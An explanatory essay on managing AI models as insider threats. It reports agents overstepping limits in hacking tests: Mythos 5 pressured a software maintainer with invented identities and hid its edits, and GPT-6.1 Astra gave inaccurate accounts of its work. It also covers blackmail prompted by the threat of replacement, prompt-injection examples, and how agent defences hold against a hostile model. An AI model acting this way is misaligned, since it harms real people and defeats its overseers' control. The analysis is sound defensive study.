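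Opus 4.7 is the hardest case for Anthropic's interpretation. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but it reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model knew the system was real and kept going for reasons Anthropic does not give. Pursuing an assigned task too far would still explain this behavior, and nothing in the runs points to any aim besides finding the hidden information. Anthropic has an interest in the milder interpretation, and when it published its account, it was arranging for METR to review the transcripts.

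*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in late July 2026. The testers had chosen to give the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

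In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

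The agent persisted when blocked, adapted, and hid what it had done from a human, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack had rarely tried to do. AISI still attributes the behaviour to the assigned task and describes the deception as a by-product. In some runs, a badly written prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for a permitted solution. AISI also found that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. A model with a general aim of gaining power or freedom might have been expected to try, although it might also have held back because it expected to fail.

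AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. The agent may have thought the maintainer was a character in the test, a factual mistake much like Mythos 5's in Anthropic's test. Its persistence is more worrying if it knew the maintainer was a real person.

Mythos 5 went to unusual lengths in both organisations' tests. But these tests were hacking challenges, where the model's job is to break in, and both organisations had switched off safeguards that the model normally has in public use. The tests don't show how Mythos 5 would behave if someone asked it to review payment software.

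### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding related problems in the model. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

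Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between getting a model to keep working when it runs into difficulty and keeping it within what the user authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on "model laziness" compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but got worse at staying within its limits. This is consistent with a model pursuing its assigned task too far because training rewarded finishing the task more reliably than stopping to ask. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

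The dishonesty is harder to interpret. The Journal called it deception, while Jain, quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, spoke more neutrally of how the model "communicates back to the user" about its work. A model that reports running a check it never ran might have made a mistake after losing track of a long task. It might have learned that reports of finished work earn higher scores. Or it might be hiding steps that the user would have forbidden. These explanations predict different patterns. A model that lost track of its work should sometimes fail to mention things it did well, whereas a model that had learned to earn higher scores would mostly err in its own favour. If a model were hiding forbidden steps, its false reports would cluster around them.

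OpenAI had not found the cause when it announced the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, to train further to reward the right behaviour, and to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. That suggests OpenAI expects to fix the problem in the later stages of training. Success would not show which explanation was right, because the same training could either correct a habit of overreaching or teach a model to avoid being caught.

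### Is it right to speak of intent?

This section has described models as believing, hiding and aiming. Paul Martin, a specialist in personnel security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, think that such words can mislead (*I'm Sorry Dave*, 2025). One of their examples is an experiment in which a model working as a stock trader received an insider tip. The model traded on the tip, though it had been told that the company disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

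A human trader who did this would plainly intend to deceive, but Martin and Mercer explain the model's behavior differently. Its prompt suggested that management disapproved, but the model's stated goal was to make money, and the disapproval had no bearing on how it pursued that goal. Most people would see that they had better do what management wants, but this isn't obvious to a language model. More generally, they argue that misleading output does not mean a model is scheming, because models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. Apparently calculated deceit may result from "probabilistic reasoning applied to ambiguous prompts or patterns in the training data".

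This explanation has some merit, particularly for experiments set in invented companies. Models learn from text that includes many stories about guilty traders who cover their tracks and desperate employees who turn to blackmail. A model given the opening of such a story may write the usual ending without having any stable tendency to act that way. If so, its behaviour should depend heavily on how the scene is written and mostly disappear in undramatic settings. The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation less well, because the agents spent days on technical work that follows no familiar plot.

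The evidence about motives is open to the same doubt, because investigators relied on reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. Martin and Mercer point out that a model produces this reasoning by statistical prediction too, so nobody should take it as a literal record of how the model reached a decision. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions may be no more reliable. Doubt about the written reasoning is a reason to give more weight to what the agents did. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' actions match their reasoning fairly well, since they wrote about probing the scorer and also built tools to do it.

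However, a model's behaviour could be directed at an outcome even if the model isn't conscious. A chess program can try to capture a queen without any known inner life. Martin and Mercer's explanation of the trading experiment depends on the model acting to achieve a goal. They also accept that something like intent could emerge in a model without being part of its design or instructions, and they conclude that AI insiders already pose security risks. Their disagreement with people who describe models as scheming is partly about terminology.

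For someone defending a system, it is more useful to know how a component reacts when obstructed than whether it has a mind. In AISI's test, a maintainer refused a malicious change. It would have helped the maintainer to know that the model might respond with more pressure, a cleaned-up history and perhaps a new identity, which a faulty program would not have done. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar point using official US definitions of insider risk, which cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" and so don't require malicious intent. They call the risk from a model with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by a person.

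The explanation for a model's behavior still matters. Pistillo and colleagues include ordinary mistakes in the comparison, but a model that has only made a mistake doesn't look for a way around the control that stopped it. The explanation also affects which fix will work. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. Clearer instructions might well have prevented much of what happened in those tests. They would have helped less at OpenAI, where many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

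If the bank's gate has been approving changes that hide incidents, the bank should block those changes immediately, whatever the cause. It can then withdraw the target for recorded incidents and send the gate more changes of the same kind. If the approvals stop, the target probably caused them, unless the gate detected the test. If they continue, and the bank can find no planted text or ordinary error behind them, a new instruction is unlikely to fix the problem.

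## How far does the comparison with human insiders hold?

Banks already depend on people whose motives they can't inspect. A reviewer who approves changes to payment software might be in debt, angry with a manager or in the pay of a criminal gang. Banks manage this risk with practices that keep most employees honest and limit what the rest can do. If those practices worked equally well on a language model, banks could manage misaligned goals the same way.

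### Who counts as an insider

NIST's *insider threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the official American definition as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to damage national security. This covers careless clerks as well as spies.

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, divides insider threats further. Unintentional threats include accidents, such as sending a confidential document to a competitor by mistyping an email address. They also include negligence, where someone knowingly ignores a rule, perhaps by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Intentional threats come from people who want to benefit themselves or act on a grievance, and some of these people work with outsiders.

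Most of the possible explanations for a bad approval by the release gate have a counterpart among human insiders. The comparison fits less well if the gate pursued its task too far. An employee who falsifies records to meet a company target is not acting on a grievance, and may believe that the company would approve. But the general definition still applies, because the employee has used authorised access and done harm. The bank can therefore treat the gate as an insider without first deciding whether it has goals of its own.

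### Managing people nobody can fully verify

Employers usually begin with vetting, which means checking a candidate's identity, criminal record and work history. For sensitive jobs they may also look into debts and associates. They then try to limit each person's access to what the job requires, which intelligence agencies call "need to know". Separation of duties splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone. At a bank, the clerk who enters a large payment can't also release it.

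Especially dangerous acts can be subject to the stricter two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present, each of whom must know enough to recognise a wrong move by the other. The US armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons. Employers also monitor what people do once they have access, and anyone who abuses that access can face prison. No single measure has to be perfect, since a thief who gets through vetting still needs an accomplice and may leave evidence.

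The US government has made some of this compulsory. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduce an executive order that requires agencies with classified networks to run programmes against insider threats. A later policy requires them to monitor users on those networks, evaluate information from personnel security, train staff to report concerns and analyse the results centrally. The order also protects lawful whistleblowing and requires agencies to respect privacy and civil liberties, which limits how closely they may watch their staff.

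### What the FBI missed about Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in November 1979. He continued, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002) estimates that he handed over 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks and received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. His spying contributed to the execution of at least three people who had been giving information to the United States.

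The FBI's vetting found nothing wrong with Robert Hanssen, an accountant with a business degree and four years in the Chicago police, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the Justice Department inspector general's report on the case. The background check did not pick up his insecurity or his fascination with espionage, which the inspector general thought probably mattered more to his decision to spy than his experiences at the FBI. Even if it had, it is unclear what the FBI would have done with the information, since plenty of loyal agents must also have enjoyed spy stories.

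The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen only once in 25 years. The investigators did not interview him, see his personnel file, or see his credit reports, and they spoke mainly to references he had supplied. Nobody ever asked him to take a polygraph test or disclose his finances. He felt safe depositing thousands of dollars of Soviet money in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

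Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to find out whether he was under suspicion, and came across the investigation looking for him, which had settled on an innocent CIA officer. The FBI could have exposed him by auditing these searches, but it reviewed such records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. When Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported in 1990 that Hanssen's wife had found unexplained cash, a supervisor dismissed the matter. When technicians found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's computer, he said he had needed it to connect a printer, and the FBI accepted this.

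The Hanssen case shows that vetting can reveal little about what someone will do years later. It is poor evidence of how well thorough monitoring works, because the FBI hardly tried it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General described the FBI's security programme before his arrest as based on trust.

### How well do the measures work?

Other agencies were stricter, and spies got into them too. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs heard testimony that foreign agents had penetrated every US agency involved in national security since the 1930s, except the Coast Guard. American courts convicted 80 employees of the federal government and its contractors of espionage between 1982 and 1999. That is a small number for a workforce of millions, but it leaves out spies who weren't caught in that period, including Hanssen, who was spying for much of it.

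Known spies often showed warning signs, but such signs are of limited use for finding spies because loyal employees show them too. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat* (2024), a Defense Department training document, cites a report in which 80 percent of known spies had shown behaviour that raised security concerns. If 1 employee in 10,000 is a spy, and 5 percent of loyal employees show the same signs, then about 1 in 600 of the employees who show them is a spy. Polygraph tests have a similar problem. In the 1990s some FBI managers asked for random tests, but the most senior managers refused, largely because they worried about false accusations.

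The FBI's reforms after Hanssen did not work quickly. In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), the inspector general followed up on 21 earlier recommendations and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007), found "mixed progress". He singled out Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst who had sent dozens of classified documents to opposition leaders in the Philippines. Aragoncillo's colleagues had raised concerns, but the FBI investigated aggressively only after another agency alerted it.

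Better compliance records would not show how well the measures work. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from NITTF, the task force that oversees the government's programmes, describes independent assessments of whether agencies have implemented the minimum standards. But an agency could meet every standard without knowing how many spies it had missed. Martin and Mercer say that many personnel security practices have little empirical support and that specialists still struggle to find reliable predictors of who will become an insider.

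These measures don't guarantee loyalty, and the people who recommend them don't claim they do. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs accepted that some employees would betray the FBI, and aimed to limit the harm and detect betrayals sooner. A bank could reasonably adopt the same aim for the release gate.

### Apollo's case for treating models as insiders

In their June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definitions to two conditions. An insider has authorised access to something valuable and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

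The memorandum argues that models now meet both parts. GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the US military, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents built on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks. The memorandum's evidence of harmful actions comes mostly from experiments like those already described, and it matches each behaviour to an official category. Secretly reporting an employer to a journalist, for example, might count as a leak if the information was classified.

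This is the basis for the claim that the risk from such models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. The claim is convincing about damage, since a leaked document does the same harm whoever leaked it. But it is also very broad. It would cover a backup program with access to every file and a bug that deletes some of them, and dealing with that program doesn't require a new theory of insiders. The claim also doesn't show that the same controls will work on people and models, because risks that do identical damage can require different precautions.

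The memorandum's argument about the rules is stronger. Most US definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency could fully comply with its insider programme without ever checking a model. Pistillo and colleagues add that this gap may make AI the greater risk, since programmes for people are already running. That may be so, but those programmes may do little in practice. Justice Department regulations required the audit function that would have exposed Hanssen, but the FBI rarely used it.

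Some practitioners already use the word "insider" for AI agents as well as humans. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from an industry group of AI developers, says that agents deployed inside an organisation can pose insider threats. Alger (2026), in *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates*, reports that CISA's revised guide takes account of AI, and quotes executives at two security companies who count AI agents as insiders. Both companies sell products for managing insider access, which gives them a commercial reason to take this view.

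Pistillo and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Agencies should test models adversarially, in conditions that resemble the actual job, to learn what harmful actions they can take and tend to take.
- They should monitor models continuously, so that they can report and block such actions.
- They should add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring.

For the release gate, the bank could plant harmful edits in old changes, have someone review a sample of approvals, and use a short program to block any change to protected files, even if the gate approves it. The program is the most valuable of these against a hostile gate because it doesn't require the bank to detect anything about the gate. Under the memorandum, agencies should also decide in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model. The memorandum doesn't specify how good the tests or controls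 must be before a model gets access, which is what the bank most needs to know.

### Five variables and the release gate

Martin and Mercer compare humans and models in more detail. They use known cases to identify five main variables on which human insiders differ, and apply each to AI.

**Intentionality** is how far the insider acts deliberately. For the gate, it corresponds to the difference between accidental and chosen failures.

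**External influence** is how far an outsider directs the insider. Recruiting a person is slow, and it is risky because the person may report the attempt. The gate reads text from everyone who submits a change, so an outsider can try to direct it with a comment in the code. A failed attempt has few consequences for the outsider unless the bank checks for such comments.

**Covertness** is how well the insider hides. A bad approval looks much like an honest mistake, and Martin and Mercer point out that a model's training data may include every known insider case. But a gate that only approves or refuses changes has fewer ways to hide what it has done than Hanssen had. It can't edit its own log or persuade a technician to drop a suspicion unless the bank gives it a way to do so.

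**Timing** is when the insider first becomes inclined to do harm. Most known human insiders became so after they were hired. A model that acquired a harmful goal in training would already have it when the bank installed the gate, so checks before deployment ought to matter more for a model than for an employee. Fixed weights also don't change in response to events at work, such as a missed promotion that might make an employee resentful. However, the supplier may update the model, and the bank's developers may keep editing its instructions until it behaves differently, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". The bank should vet an updated model again, because it is in some ways like a new employee.

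**Access** is what the insider can legitimately reach. The gate starts with much less access than most employees, but people tend to accumulate it as they change jobs, and a model could too. Engineers might let the gate read incident reports so that it can judge risks better, then let it correct small faults instead of sending them back. Each step would save time, but after a few of them the gate would be writing payment software and approving its own work, and the bank would have lost the separation of duties it requires for people.

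### Why a model can be harder to trust

The two-person rule protects a bank partly because a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice, and anyone they approach may report them. The rule is weaker among people with reasons to protect each other. John Walker, a retired naval officer who sold American codes to the Soviet Union, ran a spy ring that included his son and his brother. Two copies of a model are more alike than any two relatives, and neither has to approach the other to collude. If the gate is hostile, adding a second copy barely changes the bank's risk, as the earlier calculation showed. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, which helps only to the extent that the models differ.

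Punishment is another difficulty. Its severity did not deter Hanssen, who told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought he was likely to be caught. His letters support this. In November 2000 he wrote to his Russian handlers that American law now allowed the death penalty for what he was doing, but that they overestimated the FBI's ability to stop them.

A model has no salary or freedom to lose, and the closest equivalents to punishment are retraining and replacement. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, the prospect of replacement was one of the things that led models to do harm. Something like deterrence might still work on a gate that behaves well whenever it could be in a test, if it can't tell tests from real work. The bank could also aim deterrence at people. A supplier that had to pay for the gate's failures would have good reason to look for them, although Martin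 and Mercer note there is no agreement on who should be accountable for what an AI does.

Models can also work faster than people and in many more places at once. Hanssen's 6,000 pages over 22 years average less than one page a day. A program with the same access could copy them all in seconds, before any colleague had time to become suspicious. The gate is slower because it can act only on changes that people submit. However, hundreds of banks might install the same model, and a harmful tendency would then affect all of them at once, whereas one bank's hiring of a dishonest reviewer doesn't make reviewers at other banks dishonest.

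Finally, nobody knows how often models have harmful goals. Banks have long experience of fraud by employees, and although they miss some of it, that experience is still useful because next year's employees will be much like last year's. No such record exists for models, so the 1 percent chance used in earlier calculations was only an illustration. Even a long, clean record for one model would be limited evidence about its successor, which developers may have trained differently.

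### Why a model can be easier to trust

The bank can return the gate to exactly the same state before every test and alter one detail, such as whether a change weakens the record of the gate's decisions. If that detail alone affects the verdict, the bank has learned something about the gate that no interview could have revealed about Hanssen. An employer could not repeat the same bribe offer a thousand times under identical conditions, because the person would remember the earlier offers and probably complain. Martin and Mercer also observe that models do not tire of repeated tests and that automated tests run quickly. The main limit, as described earlier, is that a model may recognise a test.

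The bank can also record everything the gate reads and every answer it gives. In 1987 an FBI task force tried to find out who had betrayed two Soviet sources. The FBI's document controls were so poor that it couldn't establish which employees had known about the sources, so it investigated none of those employees. A bank with full records could list every change a suspect gate had approved and have someone else review those changes. The records don't show why the gate decided as it did, and they help only if someone reads them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who oversee agents may click through approvals without looking, which would give the bank only "the illusion of oversight".

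A model can be restricted far more tightly than a person. Hanssen walked into meetings uninvited, learned secrets over lunch and went back to use computers in units he had left. The bank can run the gate with no network connection and no memory of earlier changes, and accept only a yes or a no from it. No employee would work under such conditions. But without memory, the gate can't detect that a harmless-looking change completes one it approved last month.

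When the FBI suspected Hanssen, it had to leave him at work while it gathered evidence. It gave him a new job at headquarters so that it could watch him, and arrested him several weeks later. The bank, by contrast, can switch off the gate on suspicion alone. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model from every customer on the same day. Because copies share their flaws, evidence against one copy is evidence against all of them. But if the supplier has published the weights, nobody can recall other people's copies. A bank that has no replacement ready and can't release software without the gate will also be reluctant to switch it off. Any harmful changes the gate has already approved will stay in use until someone finds them.

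### What the comparison establishes

A bank with human reviewers already has components it can't verify inside its TCB, so it can't consistently reject a model just because it can't rule out a harmful motive. It would also have to show that the model's motives are more likely to be harmful than an employee's, or that its controls would be worse at containing a hostile model than a dishonest employee.

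Those controls depend on assumptions about people that the bank rarely has to think about: that two reviewers from different families are unlikely to want the same harmful change, that most employees fear prison, and that a thief will need time. The bank can't assume any of this about a model. Before it gives the gate a human reviewer's authority, it needs evidence that the check on the gate would block a harmful change the gate tried to approve, and that losses would stay tolerable until someone noticed. Much of the equivalent evidence about human reviewers comes from experience with earlier employees, but the bank would have to produce evidence about the gate by testing it and limiting what it can do.

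## Do current agent designs survive a model that works against them?

Security researchers have published many designs that limit what a language model can do. Most are meant to stop prompt injection, where an outsider attacks the model. A bank that worries its release gate might pursue its own goals needs to know how much protection would remain if the model were the attacker.

### Prompt injection and the outside attacker

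Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach a language model as a single stream of tokens. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that nothing in the model's structure separates the tokens it should obey from the tokens it should only read.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types instructions to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker leaves them in something the model will read. For example, a user asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling any AI to download and run a certain program. If the assistant treats that line as part of its task, it runs the program with the user's permissions.

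The survey lists five kinds of adversary: outsiders who use the agent, people who control content it reads, people who tamper with its components, insiders such as developers, and attackers who take over a service it depends on. The list doesn't include the model itself. One of these adversaries could make a model hostile by tampering with it, but a model that became hostile in ordinary training fits none of the five categories. This omission is reasonable in a guide to prompt injection, which an attacker can attempt with only a web page.

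### The replacement test

We can see what a design would do for the bank by imagining its model replaced with a component that has the same inputs and access but always produces the most harmful output the design permits. If a guarantee still holds after this replacement, it doesn't depend on the model's goals. Otherwise, relying on it requires separate evidence that the model is trustworthy.

Lampson's lift passes the test for passenger safety. With the worst possible scheduling software, passengers might wait all day, but the brake would still stop a lift that went too fast. If a design fails the test, its safety depends partly on the model, but it may still work well in practice because the test assumes far worse behaviour than anyone should expect from a typical model.

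### Designs that rely on the model

Dehghantanha's survey puts a model's weights in the TCB, along with the operator's standing instructions, the software that isolates the agent's tools, and the store of passwords and keys. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before it runs. These statements are compatible, because an operator can rely on a component and still check its work. But if the checks caught every harmful output, the weights would not need to be in the TCB. With the worst possible model, the checks would still stop malformed and forbidden commands, but they would let through harmful commands that the rules permit.

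*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) protects computer-use agents, which look at a screen and send clicks and keystrokes. In the paper's example, Bob asks an agent to copy a customer's review into the Description field of a product page, but the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field. Secure-CUA covers the review with a placeholder before the main model sees the screen. The main model writes a short program for its next action, such as typing the review's text into Description. A separate model reads the review only after this program is written, and supplies the text. The system finds the field using the screen with the review covered again. The review can therefore affect what the agent types but not where it types.

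Choudhary and colleagues trust the model's parameters, though they add that this doesn't imply the model makes correct decisions about untrusted content. The worst component could write a program that types into Title or deletes the product without any instruction from the review. Outsiders' text would still influence the agent only through the program, as designed, but the program itself would be malicious. In tests without attacks, the protection against outsiders lowered task completion only slightly, from 55.12 percent for an unprotected agent to 53.55 percent for Secure-CUA.

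In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) consider a different attacker, one who controls the cloud servers that an agent runs on. Their system, Omega, keeps agents and models in memory that the cloud company can't read or alter. Omega treats each model as untrusted until it has computed a fingerprint of the model's files, called a measurement. Bodea and colleagues then assume that the model behaves according to its measurement.

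A model that was hostile from the start would pass this check because it would match its own fingerprint. Omega has other protections that would still work if the model were hostile. Software outside the agent enforces rules about which tools and data it may use, and keeps a log that the agent can't alter. In one example, an agent writes summaries for a company's financial compliance staff. The rules could stop a hostile agent from sending records to an unapproved service, but not from leaving a suspicious transaction out of its summary.

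*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as a neutral party between people who don't trust each other. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted answers, "first" and "second". They then run the model in a "Trusted Capable Model Environment", which keeps no memory of the inputs. The proposal assumes that someone has already vetted the model for known backdoors and that it behaves as its users expect.

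Much of the privacy would remain even if the model were hostile. A choice between two words carries at most one bit, so a hostile model can't reveal more in one run than an honest answer can, apart from leaks such as how long it takes to reply. With ten permitted answers, the limit would be about 3.3 bits. But this limit doesn't stop the model from naming the wrong millionaire every time. The release gate also outputs only one bit, and the bank loses money when that bit is wrong.

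### What attestation proves

Bodea and colleagues rely on remote attestation, a way to check from a distance what software a machine is running. Shumailov and colleagues suggest it for their proposal too. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system on the same idea and explain how attestation works:

1. The person checking sends the machine a new random number.
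2. Protected hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code it is running. It signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key stored in the hardware.
3. The person checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

The random number prevents a dishonest operator from sending an old report. If the hash also covers the model's weights, changing even one weight produces a different hash.

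The bank most likely gets the expected hash from the copy of the model that it tested and chose. Attestation can then prove that the same model is running in production. This is useful because the test results would mean little if the supplier could quietly swap in another model. But if the tested model had a hidden goal, the model in production has it too. The trusted distribution rules of 1985 had the same limit.

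Shumailov and colleagues imagine a stricter check, in which the model is built into a chip and inspectors compare an X-ray of the chip with its blueprints. The comparison would show whether the manufacturer had followed the blueprints, but not what the model will do.

### Composable Trust

Other designs exclude the model from the TCB. Shkolnikov does so even for a model whose supplier has trained it to evade the defences. A fixed program called the monitor makes every decision about authority, without consulting the model:

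1. Each input arrives through a channel that determines its rank. From highest to lowest, the channels carry the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and text from the web. Nothing written in an input can change its rank.
2. The monitor takes the task from the highest-ranked channel.
3. The model rewrites each lower-ranked input as plain statements, leaving out any commands, and then performs the task.
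4. Anything made from several inputs gets the lowest of their ranks. An answer that draws on a web page therefore ranks no higher than the web page.
5. If the system proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough.

A rank can rise only through a separate token of authority, which text can't forge.

Because there are few ranks, Shkolnikov could check the rules exhaustively. The check covered 8,729 combinations of inputs, and no low-ranked input changed the task or authorised an action in any of them. The result extends to longer chains of inputs because adding a number to a set can never raise the set's minimum.

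This proof doesn't rely on the model, so the guarantee about actions holds even if the model works against the system. The proof does assume that the operator is honest, that inputs are assigned to the correct channel, and that the monitor and the software that carries out actions work properly.

The text the model writes has no such guarantee. Shkolnikov could only measure how often the system resisted injected instructions. With a version of Google's Gemma 4, the rate rose from 27 percent without the defence to 94 percent with it, and was 87 percent against attackers who adapted to the defence. In one failure, the system was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters and wrote a haiku instead. None of the successful attacks led to an unauthorised action. But these rates depend on the model cooperating in step 3, and the worst component could write anything.

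### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. If an attacker gets a false account number into those notes, the agent might use it weeks later. PerMIT divides the work between a reader model, which can search untrusted notes but has no tools, and a protected agent, which has tools but sees only labels in place of those notes. When the agent tries to pass a labelled item to a tool, for example as the recipient of a payment, PerMIT shows the user the exact text, and the user decides whether to allow it for that tool.

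Jiang and colleagues prove a property they call Action Integrity: the user either typed each value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it, character for character, for that tool. The proof assumes that the system labels sources correctly, that the display is accurate and that users approve only what they intend. It allows any strategy by the agent and any behaviour by the reader, so Action Integrity still holds if both models are replaced. Jiang and colleagues also checked the main single-user proofs with Lean 4, a proof-checking program.

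Their second theorem compares two runs in which the untrusted notes differ but the user types the same things, and the agent starts from the same state and makes the same random choices. If DT is everything the system displays and the user decides, and B is everything the agent does, then

DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) implies B(run 1) = B(run 2).

Untrusted notes can therefore influence the agent only through what the system displays. This theorem also holds for any strategy the agent uses, but it doesn't protect against a hostile agent, which could do the same harm in both runs.

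The limits of Action Integrity matter more if the agent is hostile. Jiang and colleagues state that it does not cover the choice to use a tool. An approval also doesn't specify the task, the time, the other values in the request or which role the approved value plays. If a user has approved two account numbers for the payment tool, a hostile agent could swap the payer and the recipient, or make the same payment twice. Jiang and colleagues class such misuse of approved values as a failure of usefulness, outside the attacks they consider, but a bank would have to count it as a loss.

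A language model can also approve values in place of the user, and it would then need its own replacement test. The worst verifier would approve whatever the attacker wanted. Jiang and colleagues ran a version of PerMIT that approves everything, and attacks succeeded in 0 to 10 percent of tests, depending on the agent's model. This result is weak evidence about a hostile agent, because the agents tested were ordinary models that may often have ignored a harmful note they were free to use.

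PerMIT's protection for shared memory depends on its reviewers. A note becomes available to everyone after N approvals, some of which may come from the f identities that an attacker controls. If each honest reviewer detects a harmful note with probability q, the theorem's upper limit on the chance that the note gets through includes the term (1 − q)^(N − f). If the same hostile model does all the reviewing, q is zero for any note that serves its goals. The term is then 1, and the theorem no longer limits that chance. In the experiments with communities of up to 90 agents, a single model family wrote, verified and reviewed the notes in each community.

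### CaMeL and Bounded Agents

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data. The planning model writes a program, and policies outside both models restrict what the program's tools may do with data from each source. If the reading model were malicious, it could supply false values but couldn't rewrite the program. A malicious planning model could write any program the policies allow, so only the policies would still limit the agent. Shkolnikov describes the policies as proved for the agent's tool calls, but Jiang and colleagues say that CaMeL left formal verification for future work. Planning a whole task in advance can also make an agent much less useful. A version of CaMeL for computer-use agents completed only 13.17 percent of the tasks in Choudhary and colleagues' tests.

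*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that the harm from prompt injection depends on what an agent has authority to do. An agent that can't send messages outside the company can't leak documents that way, whatever it reads. Muruaga leaves the model out of the TCB and has a separate gateway compare each action with what the agent has already done in that session. This catches actions that are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent might need permission to read confidential files and to send external email, but the gateway can forbid it to do both in one session. If the agent delegates work to a second agent, the second inherits all of the first's restrictions and gets no permission the first lacked.

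Muruaga's evaluation is close to the replacement test. It inserted the attacker's action directly after the model's first legitimate one, whether or not the model would have fallen for the attack. In one set of tests, the share of attacks that got data out fell from between 75 and 100 percent to zero. The gateway can also require actions to fit a task declared at the start. This reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 percent and of manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 percent.

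Muruaga's basic analysis assumes that only one participant is compromised and that the attacker can't act across sessions. Both assumptions are less safe when the attacker is the model. If one hostile model runs every agent, all of them are compromised at once, in every session. One copy could read a confidential file and save its contents somewhere permitted, and another could email them out the next day. Even within a session, the design limits the authority an agent can use, "not whether a single authorized action is the right one", as Muruaga says.

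| Design | What holds with the worst model | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical agent in the survey by Dehghantanha | Isolation of tools and checks on commands | Which permitted commands it issues |
| Secure-CUA, by Choudhary and colleagues | Outsiders' text acts only through the program | What the program does and where the agent clicks |
| Omega, by Bodea and colleagues | Isolation, outside rules and logs | Whether its work is honest |
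| Trusted Capable Model Environments, by Shumailov and colleagues | A cap on what each answer can reveal | Whether the answer is correct |
| Composable Trust, by Shkolnikov | Low-ranked inputs can't authorise actions | Everything it writes |
| PerMIT for one user, by Jiang and colleagues | Sensitive tools receive only typed or approved values | When to use a tool, and with which of those values |
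| CaMeL | Policies on tool calls | The plan |
| Bounded Agents, by Muruaga | Permissions and forbidden combinations within a session | The choice among permitted actions |

### Who decides what to release?

The bank could put a short program around its release gate that refuses any change without an approval, checks that the released code is exactly the code the model reviewed, and keeps a record. Even the worst model could not release an unapproved change or substitute different code. But it could approve a harmful change, and the program would release it.

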